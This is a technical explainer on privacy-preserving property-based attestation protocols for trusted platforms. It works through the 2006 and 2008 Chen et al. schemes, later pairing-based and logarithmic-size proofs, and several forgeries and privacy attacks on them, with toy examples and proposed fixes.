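The hash replaces a challenge from the verifier, so the host can produce the whole proof in one message. Changing T₁ or T₂ changes the hash, so the host has to choose them before it knows the challenge. If it knew the challenge first, it could choose the responses and work backwards to values of T₁ and T₂ that fit them.

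The random numbers are long enough to hide the secrets in the responses. For example, c·cs has at most 320 bits and k_cs has 400, so s_cs has almost the same distribution whatever cs is. The host also needs fresh random numbers for each proof, because if it used the same k_cs for two different challenges, the verifier could subtract one response from the other and solve for cs.

The verifier does not know T₁ and T₂, but it can recompute them from what it has received. It checks four things:

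1. **The chip's signature on C, Nv, Nt and the public values.** This shows that a genuine chip made the commitment in answer to this request.
2. **The lengths of s_cs and s_e.** These may have at most 401 and 361 bits, which prevents the tricks with long configurations and with e = 1.
3. **The certificate equation.** The verifier computes T₁ = (Z / R₁^ps)^(−c) · A′^(s_e + c·2^367) · R₀^(s_cs) · S^(s_v) mod n.
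4. **The commitment equation.** It computes T₂ = C^(−c) · g^(s_cs) · h^(s_r) mod P.

The verifier then hashes the recomputed T₁ and T₂ with the other inputs and accepts if the result is c. The recomputation works because each response contains c times a secret. In each equation, these terms together produce the right-hand side raised to the power c. The factor with exponent −c cancels this, leaving the T that the host started with.

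### Why the host subtracts 2^367 from e

The issuer draws e from a narrow range just above 2^367, the smallest 368-bit number. The host can therefore show that e is in about the right range by showing e − 2^367 is small. It subtracts 2^367 from e when it computes s_e, and the verifier adds c·2^367 back in the certificate equation.

The paper by Chen and colleagues is inconsistent about what the host subtracts from e. Its formal statement of what the host proves uses 2^ℓe, where ℓe = 368 is the length of e, but its computation and verification equation use 2^(ℓe−1), or 2^367. The computation is right, and Camenisch's account of the same technique agrees with it. An implementation that followed the formal statement for the host and the printed equation for the verifier would reject honest platforms. Changing the verifier to use 2^368 would not fix this, because e − 2^368 is a negative number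 of about 367 bits, and multiplying it by the challenge would give a response far too long to pass the length check.

### Why a host with another configuration fails

The toy numbers show what happens when the chip's configuration and the certificate do not match. The toy e has three bits, so the host subtracts 2² = 4 from it. Let the random numbers be k_e = 2, k_cs = 4, k_v = 6 and k_r = 4, which give T₁ = 15 and T₂ = 8, and suppose the challenge is 3. An honest host with configuration 5 computes

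s_e = 2 + 3·(7 − 4) = 11

s_cs = 4 + 3·5 = 19

s_v = 6 + 3·(−11) = −27

s_r = 4 + 3·6 = 22

The value of Z / R₁^ps is 60 / 64² = 4 mod 77, so the verifier recomputes

T₁ = 4⁻³ · 37²³ · 16¹⁹ · 4⁻²⁷ = 15 mod 77

T₂ = 4⁻³ · 3¹⁹ · 2²² = 8 mod 23

and both match. (Had the host subtracted 8 from e, as in the formal statement, the verifier would have got T₁ = 36.)

Now suppose that the platform runs configuration 6, for which the host has no certificate. The chip commits to 6, and with r = 6 the commitment is 12. The host still has the certificate for 5, which it can download like anyone else. It has to use either 5 or 6 when it computes s_cs, and one of the equations fails each time:

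| Configuration in the commitment | Configuration used for s_cs | T₁ (should be 15) | T₂ (should be 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 8 |
| 6 | 5 | 15 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 71 | 8 |

If a host could answer two different challenges for the same T₁ and T₂, subtracting one s_cs from the other and dividing by the difference between the challenges would give a single number that satisfies both equations. In the toy example, the honest host's response to a challenge of 1 would be 9, and (19 − 9) / (3 − 1) = 5. A host that can reliably answer challenges must therefore know a number that is both certified and committed. Modulo n, the division might not give a whole number, but Camenisch shows that this too would break the strong RSA assumption. The argument does not cover someone who knows the prime factors of n, but only the issuer knows them, and it can certify any configuration it likes without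 cheating in the proof.

This argument depends on the length check because the two equations use different groups. In the toy commitment, exponents that differ by 11 are equivalent, so 12 matches 1. A platform with configuration 1 could therefore use the altered certificate for configuration 12, put 12 in its responses and satisfy both equations, although nobody had certified either number. With full-sized numbers, a cheating platform would have to add a multiple of e to a certified configuration until it matched the chip's value modulo Q, and the result would be hundreds of bits too long. Because Q has at least 403 bits, the configuration the chip measured is the only number that matches the commitment and is short enough to pass the check.

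A dishonest host cannot replace C, because the chip signed it, and Nv stops the host from reusing an old signature. The host would have to compute a discrete logarithm to open C as a different configuration, and break the strong RSA assumption to forge a new certificate.

### The size of the evidence

The lengths that Chen and colleagues specify determine how much data the platform sends. The following figures assume that the chip has a 2,048-bit RSA attestation key and that Q is 403 bits long, the minimum.

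| Part of the evidence | Bits |
|---|---|
| Masked certificate value, A′ | 2,048 |
| Chip's signature | 2,048 |
| Chip's random number, Nt | 80 |
| Commitment, C | 1,632 |
| Challenge, c | 160 |
| Response for v′ | 2,738 |
| Response for cs | 401 |
| Response for e | 361 |
| Response for r | 644 |
| Total | 10,112 |

The total is 1,264 bytes. Replacing the 160-bit hashes of 2006 with 256-bit ones would add about 100 bytes if the two large moduli stayed the same. Neither the size of the proof nor the time needed to create or check it depends on how many configurations the issuer has certified. An issuer could certify a million patch combinations without slowing any attestation, but it would have to sign a million certificates because each one covers a single configuration. At 619 bytes each, the certificates would take up about 620 MB.

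The platform can also prove that its configuration is not on a revocation list, but this requires a separate proof that grows with the list.

### What the security theorem covers

Chen and colleagues state a theorem that the protocol is secure in the random oracle model if the strong RSA and discrete logarithm assumptions hold. The model treats the hash function as if it returned a truly random answer to every new input. Real hash functions only approximate this, but many widely used signature schemes rely on the same idealisation.

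The theorem compares the protocol with an imaginary one in which an incorruptible party looks at the configuration and tells the verifier only whether it has the property. For every attack on the real protocol, there must be an attack on the imaginary one with practically the same result. Since the imaginary party never lies or reveals the configuration, an attacker can't make the real protocol give a false answer or reveal the configuration either. The paper only outlines the proof and leaves the details to an extended version.

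The theorem covers evidence authentication, which the paper calls unforgeability, and configuration privacy, which it calls unlinkability. It does not guarantee unlinkability in Sadeghi and Stüble's sense, because a verifier can still recognise a platform by its attestation key. To prevent this, the chip can use a new key each time and authenticate it with Direct Anonymous Attestation.

Someone who could factor n or compute discrete logarithms, for instance with a large quantum computer, could forge evidence from then on. But evidence recorded earlier would still not reveal the configurations if the host had used Camenisch's longer mask and the issuer had formed its key correctly. This is because the commitment hides cs even from someone with unlimited computing power, and the masked certificate and the responses contain practically no information about it.

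### Shorter proofs with pairings

Most of the 1.3 kB comes from RSA-sized numbers, and later designs tried to avoid these. Chen, Yu and Chen (2010), in *A Protocol for Bilinear Parings-Based Attestation*, criticised the 2006 protocol's long keys and slow operations, and proposed to use pairings on elliptic curves instead. A pairing is a function that takes two elements of a group and satisfies

pairing(g^a, g^b) = pairing(g, g)^(a·b)

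A bilinear pairing lets a verifier check that hidden exponents multiply to the right value, so an issuer can build certificates from such products instead of from roots modulo n. Elliptic-curve groups also need much shorter numbers than RSA for the same security.

*一种基于TCM的属性证明协议* ("A property attestation protocol based on the TCM", 冯 and 秦 [Feng and Qin], 2010) presents a version for the Trusted Cryptographic Module (TCM), China's counterpart to the TPM. Apart from the chip's signature, its evidence consists of one hash, six group elements and five exponents, according to a later comparison in *An efficient property-based authentication scheme in the standard model* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2019). At 256 bits each, these would take up 384 bytes, against about 1,000 in the 2006 protocol. However, Feng and Qin's model includes a trusted third party that stays online, which the 2006 protocol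 avoided.

Chu and Yu (2012), in *A New Efficient Property-Based Attestation Protocol Based on Elliptic Curves*, aimed to reduce the TPM's work in particular. They report that their protocol is significantly more efficient and uses fewer TPM resources. Its security depends on the discrete logarithm assumption and on q-SDH, a newer assumption about groups of this kind, again in the random oracle model.

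Yue and colleagues wanted to avoid the random oracle model. Their scheme is secure only if nobody can factor the order of the group, so each group element has to be about as long as an RSA modulus. The evidence contains only six elements besides the chip's signature, but at 2,048 bits each they come to 1.5 kB, which is more than the whole of the 2006 evidence. The small number of elements therefore doesn't by itself make the evidence an improvement on Feng and Qin's.

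The scheme also gives up much of the privacy. For every attestation, the verifier sends the commitment to the issuer to check whether the certificate is still valid. The issuer raises the commitment to a secret power, which removes the random part, and looks up the configuration in its database. The issuer therefore learns what a platform is running every time the platform attests.

The issuer's lookup is also needed for security, because a host can change the property in its certificate. The main part of a certificate is g^(ps/(γ + cs)), where γ is the issuer's secret key. A host can raise this to the power ps*/ps and get a certificate for any other property, ps*, without knowing γ. The proof would still verify, but the lookup would reveal the change because the issuer has no record of certifying that configuration for ps*. This trick fails in the 2006 protocol, where a certificate for another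 property would require a new root modulo n.

Using an elliptic curve reduces the chip's computation, but pairing-based schemes still need a new kind of chip, one that can sign a commitment to its own registers. In the scheme by Yue and colleagues, the TPM computes C = g^cs · h^r and signs it. *Trusted Computing* (Feng, 2017) describes the same division of labour for the Chinese chip, which commits to the configuration and signs the commitment with both random numbers before the host disguises the certificate.

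## How can a platform prove its configuration is on an agreed list without a certificate issuer?

Two companies that want to exchange confidential files may have no certificate issuer they both trust. Each can still judge for itself which configurations are safe, but may not want to tell the other which one it runs. In 2008 Chen and colleagues published a protocol for this case. The platform and the verifier agree on a list of acceptable configurations, cs₁ to csₙ, and the platform proves that its configuration is on the list without revealing which entry it is.

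In the 2008 protocol, a configuration has the property exactly when it appears on the list, so the proof does not refer to isolation or any other behaviour. The verifier needs the exact measurements of every acceptable configuration, which it did not need in the 2006 protocol. The 2008 protocol therefore resolves the privacy objection to binary attestation, but verifiers still have to keep up with every patch.

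### From one commitment to a ring of keys

The TPM does almost the same work as in the 2006 protocol, and the host does something quite different with the result:

1. The verifier sends a random number, Nv.
2. The TPM picks a random number r and commits to its actual configuration with C = g^cs · h^r mod P.
3. It signs C and Nv with its attestation key, and gives the signature, C and r to the host.
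4. For every entry on the list, the host computes y_j = C / g^cs_j mod P.
5. The host makes a ring signature on Nv, using y₁ to yₙ as the public keys and r as its private key. It sends this to the verifier with C and the chip's signature.
6. The verifier checks the chip's signature, computes the same y₁ to yₙ for itself, and checks the ring signature against them.

When cs_j is the platform's own configuration, the division in step 4 removes g^cs and leaves h^r. The host knows r, so it has the private key for that entry. For any other entry, a power of g remains, so y_j = g^(cs − cs_j) · h^r. This is also a power of h, but the host would have to compute a discrete logarithm to find the exponent.

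Take the toy numbers from the 2006 protocol again: P = 23, Q = 11, g = 3 and h = 2. The agreed list is {2, 5, 7}, the platform runs configuration 5, and the chip picks r = 6. The commitment is C = 4, as before, and both sides compute these keys:

| Entry | g^cs_j | Public key y_j | Private key (power of h that gives y_j) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 13 | 18 | 6, which is r |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

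With numbers this small, anyone can find the 8 and the 1 by trial. With a 1,024-bit P, the size that Chen and colleagues suggest, the host cannot do this and has only the 6.

The verifier can choose g and h itself, because knowing the logarithm between them would not help it learn cs. The platform should check that both have order Q. Otherwise the verifier could raise C to the power Q, which removes h^r, and learn something about cs from what remains.

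The chip should also sign g and h, as it does in the 2006 protocol. In the 2008 version it signs only C and Nv, so the host, which relays every message to the chip, could give it a different g. Suppose a host with configuration 6 gives the chip 8 instead of g = 3. Since 8⁶ and 3⁵ are both 13 modulo 23, the chip would produce a commitment that looks like one to configuration 5.

### Making the signature

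For the ring signature, Chen and colleagues recommend a scheme from an appendix to a paper by Abe, Ohkubo and Suzuki, *1-out-of-n Signatures from a Variety of Keys*. It extends the Schnorr signature, which has the same sequence of random value, hashed challenge and response as the 2006 proof. In the ring version every key has its own challenge. The signer picks the challenges for the keys it cannot use, and the hash then fixes the one for the key it can. In the toy example the host has the key for the second entry, and signs as follows:

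1. It picks a random α = 7 and random challenges for the other two entries, c₁ = 3 and c₃ = 9.
2. It computes z = h^α · y₁^c₁ · y₃^c₃ = 2⁷ · 3³ · 2⁹ mod 23 = 13.
3. It hashes z together with the public keys, the group parameters and Nv. Suppose that the result is c = 5.
4. The three challenges must add up to c, so c₂ = 5 − 3 − 9 = 4 mod 11.
5. It computes the response s = α − c₂ · r = 7 − 4 · 6 = 5 mod 11.

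The signature is s = 5 with the challenges 3, 4 and 9. The verifier computes

h^s · y₁^c₁ · y₂^c₂ · y₃^c₃ = 2⁵ · 3³ · 18⁴ · 2⁹ mod 23 = 13

which equals the host's z. Hashing it gives 5 again, and 3 + 4 + 9 = 5 mod 11, so the verifier accepts.

The 2008 paper describes the ring signature with g as the base, but the protocol needs h. In the example, h is 2 and g is 3. The host has the exponent 6, because 18 = 2⁶ mod 23. To sign with base 3, it would need the exponent 9, because 18 = 3⁹ mod 23. Finding that exponent means solving another discrete logarithm, so an honest host could not sign if the protocol were implemented as printed.

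The paper's protocol also draws the random challenges from all numbers with as many bits as Q, and some of these are larger than Q. The challenge for the host's own entry is always smaller than Q, because the host reduces it. In the toy example, the verifier could tell from a challenge of 13 that the entry isn't the platform's. Abe and colleagues avoid this leak by drawing every challenge from 0 to Q − 1.

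### Why the verifier cannot tell which entry is real

Chen and colleagues define configuration privacy as a game. The attacker plays the verifier, controls the network, and may take over every host except the one it is attacking. It wins if it correctly names the platform's configuration from the list. A random guess succeeds with probability 1/n for a list of n configurations. They prove that no attacker can do better, even with unlimited computing power.

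The proof assumes an attacker who does better, and uses it to break either the commitment or the anonymity of the ring signature. That is impossible because both hide their secrets unconditionally. The toy example shows why computing power doesn't help. Each of the three configurations could have produced exactly the evidence that the verifier received:

| Configuration | Chip's random r | Host's random α | Challenges picked at random |
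|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 7 | c₂ = 4, c₃ = 9 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | c₁ = 3, c₃ = 9 |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | c₁ = 3, c₂ = 4 |

All three rows lead to C = 4, s = 5 and the challenges 3, 4 and 9. The random choices in each row are equally likely, so a verifier that can compute every private key still has no reason to prefer one row. The theorem covers only one list. A verifier that tries several lists can compare the results, so the platform needs a policy to prevent this.

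### A forgery that the security proof misses

The game for evidence authentication starts with a platform that has a genuine TPM and a configuration that isn't on the list. The attacker controls the host and can send the chip any messages it likes. It wins if the verifier accepts. Chen and colleagues bound its chance of success by

q² / 2¹⁶⁰ + ε_TPM + ε_ring + ε_dlog

where q is the number of protocol runs and the other terms are the chances of forging a chip signature, forging a ring signature and solving the discrete logarithm problem.

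The proof rules out the attacker's options one at a time. Replaying old evidence works only if the verifier repeats a 160-bit random number, which accounts for the first term. If the attacker can't forge the chip's signature, C must be a real commitment to the unlisted configuration. The attacker then has to forge the ring signature or know the private key r′ for some y_j. With r′, it could open C as two different configurations, which would give it the logarithm between g and h, as in the 2006 protocol. The theorem assumes that the TPM is intact. If someone extracts a chip's attestation key, the verifier has to rely on that key being revoked.

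The weak point is ε_ring. Abe and colleagues define unforgeability for public keys that the signers generate independently. Here all the keys come from one commitment, and the host knows exactly how they are related. Multiplying out the product that the verifier computes shows what it can do with this knowledge:

y₁^c₁ · … · yₙ^cₙ = C^(c₁ + … + cₙ) / g^(c₁·cs₁ + … + cₙ·csₙ)

The host needs challenges c₁, …, cₙ that add up to the hash value c and satisfy c₁·cs₁ + … + cₙ·csₙ = c·cs mod Q, where cs is its own configuration and cs₁, …, csₙ are the configurations on the list. These two linear equations have a solution whenever the list has at least two different entries. The powers of g then cancel, leaving only h^(r·c), which the host can account for because it knows r.

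Suppose the platform runs configuration 6, which is not on the list {2, 5, 7}. With r = 6 the chip's commitment is 12, and the keys are 9, 8 and 6. The host picks α = 7 and computes z = 2⁷ = 13, without picking any challenges beforehand. If the hash is again 5, it needs

c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 5 mod 11

2c₁ + 5c₂ + 7c₃ = 6 · 5 = 8 mod 11

One solution is 3, 6 and 7. The response is s = α − c · r = 7 − 5 · 6 = 10 mod 11. The verifier computes 2¹⁰ · 9³ · 8⁶ · 6⁷ mod 23 = 13 and accepts a platform that should have failed. With full-sized numbers, the same calculation takes a fraction of a second because it involves no discrete logarithm. The protocol therefore hides the configuration but does not authenticate it when used with the ring signature that Chen and colleagues recommend.

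A different ring signature repairs this at no extra cost in size. In the main scheme from Abe and colleagues, the signer hashes the keys one at a time, and the hash from each entry becomes the challenge for the next. An honest host with configuration 5 would sign like this:

1. It picks α = 7 and hashes h⁷ = 13. Suppose this gives c₃ = 9.
2. It picks a random response s₃ = 4 and hashes h⁴ · y₃⁹ = 4. Suppose this gives c₁ = 3.
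3. It picks s₁ = 2 and hashes h² · y₁³ = 16. Suppose this gives c₂ = 4.
4. It closes the ring with s₂ = α − c₂ · r = 7 − 4 · 6 = 5 mod 11.

It sends c₁ and the three responses. The verifier starts from c₁ = 3 and repeats the hashes around the ring, getting 4, then 9, and then 3 again.

The forgery fails here because each hash covers the product for a single key, so the host cannot cancel a power of g in one key against a power of g in another. Abe and colleagues prove, in the random oracle model, that a forger must know at least one of the private keys. Somewhere in the ring, the forger has to fix the value it will hash before it learns the challenge for that entry. As in the 2006 proof, responses to two different challenges at that point would reveal the secret, which here is the private key. This argument holds however the keys are related. If a host with an unlisted configuration could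 sign, it would therefore reveal the logarithm of h to base g, which is the conclusion the 2008 proof was meant to reach.

### The cost of a long list

Each of the two ring signatures consists of n + 1 numbers, or 20(n + 1) bytes at the 160 bits per number that Chen and colleagues suggest. The commitment adds 128 bytes and the chip's signature adds 256. An older kind of ring signature, which Abe and colleagues use for comparison, also works with related keys. It needs two numbers per entry, so it is nearly twice as long.

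Excluding the chip's signature, which both protocols need, the 2006 protocol's evidence is 1,008 bytes however many configurations the issuer has certified. The 2008 protocol's list-based evidence is 208 bytes for three entries and reaches 1,008 bytes at 43. This comparison slightly favours the 2008 protocol because its P is shorter; with the 1,632-bit P of 2006, its evidence would exceed 1,008 bytes at 40 entries. If the list held the million or so combinations of twenty optional patches, the evidence would be about 21 MB for every attestation.

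The computation grows in the same way, because the host and the verifier each have to process every key. They can store the g^cs_j values and reuse them until the list changes. The chip's work doesn't depend on the list. Beyond what binary attestation requires, the chip has to generate one random number and compute g^cs · h^r. Chen and colleagues thought that existing TPMs could do this after a firmware update, since the hardware already supported every operation.

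They also considered having the host pass the list and Nv to the TPM, which would compare each entry with its own configuration and sign the list and Nv together with a 1 if it found a match or a 0 if it didn't. The evidence would be a single signature, the verifier would have almost nothing to compute, and the forgery above would be impossible because the TPM makes the comparison itself.

Chen and colleagues rejected this design because a TPM has very little memory. The host would have to send a long list in pieces, which complicates the command and slows attestation. Sorting a list of n entries would cut the number of comparisons to about log₂ n. The objection is much weaker for a short list that fits in the chip's memory, and the design's simplicity is then a considerable advantage.

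### Proofs that grow more slowly than the list

Chen and colleagues (2008) left open the problem of finding a protocol whose communication and computation both grow more slowly than the list. Groth and Kohlweiss solved the communication part in *One-Out-of-Many Proofs* (2015). They start from the same quotients, C / g^cs_j, and prove that one of them is a power of h whose exponent the prover knows. Their proof encodes the entry's position in binary, so its length grows with the number of bits in the position.

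Suppose the list has four entries, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the platform's is 10. The host commits to the bits 1 and 0 separately and proves that each commitment contains a 0 or a 1. It then receives a random challenge, x, and for each bit reveals f = bit · x + a, where a is a random number that hides the bit. Here f₁ = x + a₁ and f₂ = a₂. From these the verifier computes a weight for every entry. The weight is a product with one factor for each bit of the entry's number, f if the bit is 1 and x − f if it is 0:

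| Entry | Weight | Highest power of x |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | −a₁ · (x − a₂) | x |
| 01 | −a₁ · a₂ | none |
| 10 | (x + a₁) · (x − a₂) | x² |
| 11 | (x + a₁) · a₂ | x |

Only the weight for the platform's own entry contains x². The verifier raises each quotient to its weight and multiplies the results. Before it received x, the host had to send values that cancel all the lower powers of x. This leaves entry 10's quotient raised to the power x², which the host shows is a power of h. A host without a matching entry would have to guess x in advance to make the terms cancel.

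The proof contains 7 · log₂ n + 1 numbers, each of which takes 32 bytes on a 256-bit elliptic curve. The table compares its size with that of a ring signature on the same curve. Both sizes exclude the commitment and the chip's signature.

| Entries on the list | Ring signature (bytes) | Groth and Kohlweiss (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 288 | 704 |
| 64 | 2,080 | 1,376 |
| 1,024 | 32,800 | 2,272 |
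| 1,048,576 | 33,554,464 | 4,512 |

The verifier still has to go through the whole list, but it needs only about two multiplications per entry instead of a full exponentiation. The host needs about 2 · log₂ n multiplications per entry, or 42 million in total for the longest list in the table. The chip's commitment has the same form as in 2008, so a platform could switch to this proof by changing only the host's software.

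*DualRing* (Yuen, Esgin and colleagues, 2021) also reaches logarithmic size, by compressing a ring signature. But before compression, the signature consists of one response and n challenges that add up to the hash, like the one Chen and colleagues recommended. The scheme is meant for signers who generate their own keys. If the keys were derived from a single commitment, a host could again choose the challenges so that the powers of g cancel, and the compression would not prevent this.

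Another approach is to sign each entry on the list, which keeps the proof at a constant size. The host proves that it knows a signature on the configuration in its commitment, without revealing the signature or the configuration. *A Practical Set-Membership Proof for Privacy-Preserving NFC Mobile Ticketing* (2015) builds such a proof for phones and notes that the verifier could sign the entries. For attestation, this amounts to the 2006 protocol with the verifier as its own certificate issuer. The verifier signs the n entries only once per list. The platform should check all n signatures before it attests. If the verifier left one entry with an invalid signature, only platforms with that configuration would be unable to answer, so failing to answer would reveal their configuration.

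Accumulators, which condense a whole set into one short value, are another option for very large lists. According to *Curve Trees*, by Campanelli, Hall-Andersen and Kamp, the efficient versions in use often need a trusted third party to generate their set-up. In attestation, this would bring back the kind of party that the 2008 protocol removed. *Curve Trees* avoids the trusted set-up, and a later paper, *Curve Forests*, lets a prover show several memberships at once. This could suit a platform that checks its firmware, boot loader and operating system against separate lists. If the chip could commit to each component separately, twenty optional patches would need a list of about twenty components instead of a million combinations.

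### Who decides what goes on the list

Without a certificate issuer, someone else has to decide that configurations 2, 5 and 7 keep programs isolated and that configuration 6 does not. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that in some applications the two parties won't be able to judge this themselves and will have to rely on others. Property attestation for AI models still relies on others in this way. In *PAL*M* (2026), a design for large generative models, the verifier obtains the reference values for each property from a trusted authority.

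The protocol does remove the need for both sides to trust the same authority. The verifier can take advice from one laboratory and the platform's owner from another, and neither laboratory has to sign anything in a special format or know that the protocol exists. A third party must still certify that the attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM, but it learns nothing about the configuration from doing so.

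The two sides then have to agree on one list. Chen and colleagues suggest negotiating it the way a browser and a web server choose an encryption method. The platform proposes a list, and the verifier selects the entries it accepts. The platform should refuse to continue if too few entries remain to hide its own configuration. This works well for two organisations that each know a few dozen configurations. A public service with thousands of kinds of client would need a much longer list, and someone would have to examine every entry.

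## What can the verifier still learn, and how are bad configurations withdrawn?

A successful attestation always tells the verifier that the platform's configuration belongs to some set, either an agreed list or the configurations that an issuer has certified for a property. The proofs in the 2006 and 2008 protocols are meant to hide everything else, but a verifier that can choose the set may choose a revealing one. Li, He and colleagues argued in *On privacy of property-based remote attestation* (2009) that property-based attestation does not inherently keep the configuration private, and described three ways for a malicious verifier to analyse it. Software can also be identified outside the protocol, for example with nmap, which can recognise an operating system from its network traffic. Chen and colleagues mentioned this problem in 2006 but left it out of scope.

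### Asking more than once

Suppose 64 configurations are in use and the verifier may propose the list. It first proposes any 32 of them. If the platform passes, its configuration is one of those 32; otherwise it is one of the others. The verifier then proposes half of the remaining 32, and continues halving in this way. After six runs only one configuration is left.

In 2008 Chen and colleagues asked platforms to adopt a privacy policy that prevents this and to refuse lists that are too short. They didn't work out the details, and a minimum length alone is not enough. If the verifier numbers the configurations from 0 to 63 in binary, it can make six lists, each containing the 32 configurations that have a 1 in a particular position. A platform in configuration 37, which is 100101 in binary, passes with the first, fourth and sixth lists and fails with the others, so the verifier learns its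 exact configuration even though every list has 32 entries.

The platform must therefore track which configurations are still consistent with all its answers, and stop answering before too few remain. Failures count as answers, and so do refusals if the platform refuses only when its own configuration is missing from the list. The record must also cover every verifier that could recognise the platform, because verifiers can pool their results. A simpler policy is to accept only one published list for each purpose.

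The 2006 protocol has a similar weakness, even though the verifier names a property instead of a list. Six properties, each true of a suitably chosen half of the configurations, would also identify one configuration out of 64. The verifier needs the issuer to certify such properties, so the platform's owner has to check what the issuer certifies.

### Popular configurations

A long list hides little if most platforms run the same thing. Suppose a list has 20 entries, 80% of platforms run one of them, and the other 19 share the rest equally. A verifier that always guesses the popular entry is right 80% of the time. In bits, the usual measure of uncertainty, 20 equally likely entries would hide log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits. Here the figure is

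0.8 · log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 · log₂(19/0.2) = 1.6 bits

The verifier could have made the same guess before the attestation began, so the protocol does not cause this loss. But the 2008 guarantee that no attacker can do better than a random guess among n entries holds only when all entries are equally likely. A platform's policy should therefore be based on market shares as well as the number of entries.

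### The revocation check from 2006

An issuer may certify a configuration and later learn of a serious bug in it. The certificate remains mathematically valid, so the verifier needs another way to reject the configuration. In the 2006 protocol, the issuer would usually publish a list of revoked configurations, and the host proves that the configuration in its commitment C = g^cs · h^r differs from each of them. The platform and verifier can also negotiate the list between themselves.

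Call the revoked configurations cs₁ to csₘ. The check takes these steps, all modulo P:

1. Both sides compute G_j = C / g^cs_j for every revoked configuration.
2. The host sends U = u^r, where u is a third generator of the same group as g and h.
3. The host picks a random number β and sends D_j = h^(rβ) · G_j^(−β) for every revoked configuration.
4. The host proves in zero knowledge that it used the r from the commitment and the same β throughout.
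5. The verifier accepts if the proof is valid and no D_j equals 1.

To see why this works, substitute the commitment into G_j. This gives G_j = g^(cs − cs_j) · h^r, and therefore

D_j = h^(rβ) · g^(−β(cs − cs_j)) · h^(−rβ) = g^(−β(cs − cs_j))

The powers of h cancel. If the platform runs the revoked configuration cs_j, the exponent is zero and D_j = 1. Otherwise D_j is some other element of the group, and because β is random, the verifier learns from a single D_j only that cs is not cs_j.

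In the toy group from the earlier examples (P = 23, Q = 11, g = 3, h = 2), a platform has configuration 5, r = 6 and C = 4. The revoked configurations are 6 and 9, and β = 4. The host sends 3^(−4·(5−6)) = 3⁴ = 12 for configuration 6 and 3^(−4·(5−9)) = 3¹⁶ = 13 for configuration 9. Neither value is 1, so the platform passes.

### How the printed check reveals the configuration

Two revoked entries are enough to break configuration privacy, because the host uses the same β for both. Dividing one value by the other removes cs:

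D_k / D_j = g^(β(cs_k − cs_j))

The verifier knows both revoked configurations, so it can divide the exponent by their difference modulo Q and obtain g^β. The only unknown in the equation D_j = (g^β)^(cs_j − cs) is then cs, and the verifier can try each candidate in turn.

In the toy example, 13 / 12 = 3 mod 23. The revoked configurations differ by 3, so this is g^(3β). Since 3 · 4 = 1 mod 11, the verifier raises it to the power 4 and gets g^β = 3⁴ = 12. If the acceptable configurations are 2, 5 and 7, it can now work out what each would have sent for revoked configuration 6:

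| Candidate | Expected value, 12^(6 − candidate) mod 23 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 13 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 7 | 2 |

The host sent 12, so the platform runs configuration 5. The certificates are public, so the verifier has the list of candidate configurations. With full-sized numbers, it needs one exponentiation per candidate and no discrete logarithms. An honest verifier that uses the issuer's own revocation list receives everything needed to identify the configuration this way, and so does anyone who sees the messages.

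The attack follows directly from the equations in the 2006 paper, and there seems to be no published account of it. The extended version of the paper by Chen and colleagues may contain a corrected check, but that version no longer seems to be online.

Using a fresh β for every revoked entry stops the attack, because the quotient of two values then contains two unrelated random numbers. *Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2007) does this in a scheme that lets a chip prove its secret key is not on a revocation list. For one type of list, the scheme shares a single random number among all entries, which makes the proof much more efficient. The privacy argument for this shortcut relies on the secret being a random 208-bit key, which nobody can guess. The shortcut is unsafe for configurations because they come from a public list.

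The value U = u^r can also reveal the configuration. The paper doesn't specify who chooses u, and a verifier that chose u = h^x for a known x could compute U^(1/x) = h^r, divide C by it and test the resulting g^cs against its candidates. Both sides should therefore derive u by hashing a public string, so that nobody knows x. Even then, someone able to compute discrete logarithms in the future could recover the configuration from recorded evidence, whereas the commitment C alone would still hide it. The host could omit U by proving the relation between r and β directly on C, but this adds one response per entry.

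### How a revoked platform can pass

The printed check also fails at its main task, which is to reject revoked configurations. As in the other proofs, the host picks random numbers, computes values T_j from them and hashes these to get the challenge c. But the hash does not cover the D_j. A host with a revoked configuration can therefore hash a false T_j, learn the challenge, and then choose a D_j that satisfies the verifier's equation. In the paper, the host sends the D_j before the proof, but the verifier sends nothing in between, so the host can prepare both together.

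Suppose the platform runs configuration 6, which has been revoked. With r = 6 its commitment is C = 12, and G = 12 / 3⁶ = 18. An honest host would have to send D = 1. The dishonest one proceeds as follows:

1. It takes β = 4 and α = rβ = 2 mod 11, and picks the random numbers k_α = 3 and k_β = 5.
2. The correct T would be h³ · G⁻⁵ = 18. The host multiplies this by 3 and hashes the result, 8, instead.
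3. Suppose the challenge is 5. The host computes its responses as usual: s_α = 3 + 5·2 = 13 and s_β = 5 + 5·4 = 25.
4. The verifier will compute h¹³ · G⁻²⁵ / D⁵ = 18 / D⁵ and expect 8. The host solves for D and sends 9.

Since 9 isn't 1, the verifier concludes that configuration 6 is not the one in the commitment. The host can complete the rest of the proof honestly. Solving for D takes one division modulo Q, which is just as easy with full-sized numbers. Including every D_j in the hash prevents the forgery, because the host then has to choose them before it knows the challenge.

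Both repairs are simple, but they make the check larger. As printed, the check adds about 516 bytes to the evidence, plus 204 bytes for each revoked configuration. With a separate β for each entry, the host must also send two responses per entry, which raises the size per entry to about 365 bytes. A hundred revoked configurations would then add about 37 kB, compared with 1.3 kB for the attestation itself.

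### Probing with the revoked list

Even a repaired check can reveal the platform's configuration if the verifier can propose the revoked configurations. The verifier could put all 64 configurations on the list, and the single D_j that equals 1 would identify the platform's configuration in one run. A careful host first checks the list for its own configuration and declines to answer if it is there. But declining also shows that the configuration is on the list, so the verifier can go back to halving the set of candidates and identify the configuration in six runs.

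The platform can protect itself by accepting only lists that the issuer has signed. In Brickell and Li's scheme, the prover checks the revocation manager's signature on the list before it answers. For lists of configurations, the platform should also make sure that everyone receives the same list, because a dishonest issuer could otherwise sign a special one for a colluding verifier.

### Other ways to withdraw a configuration

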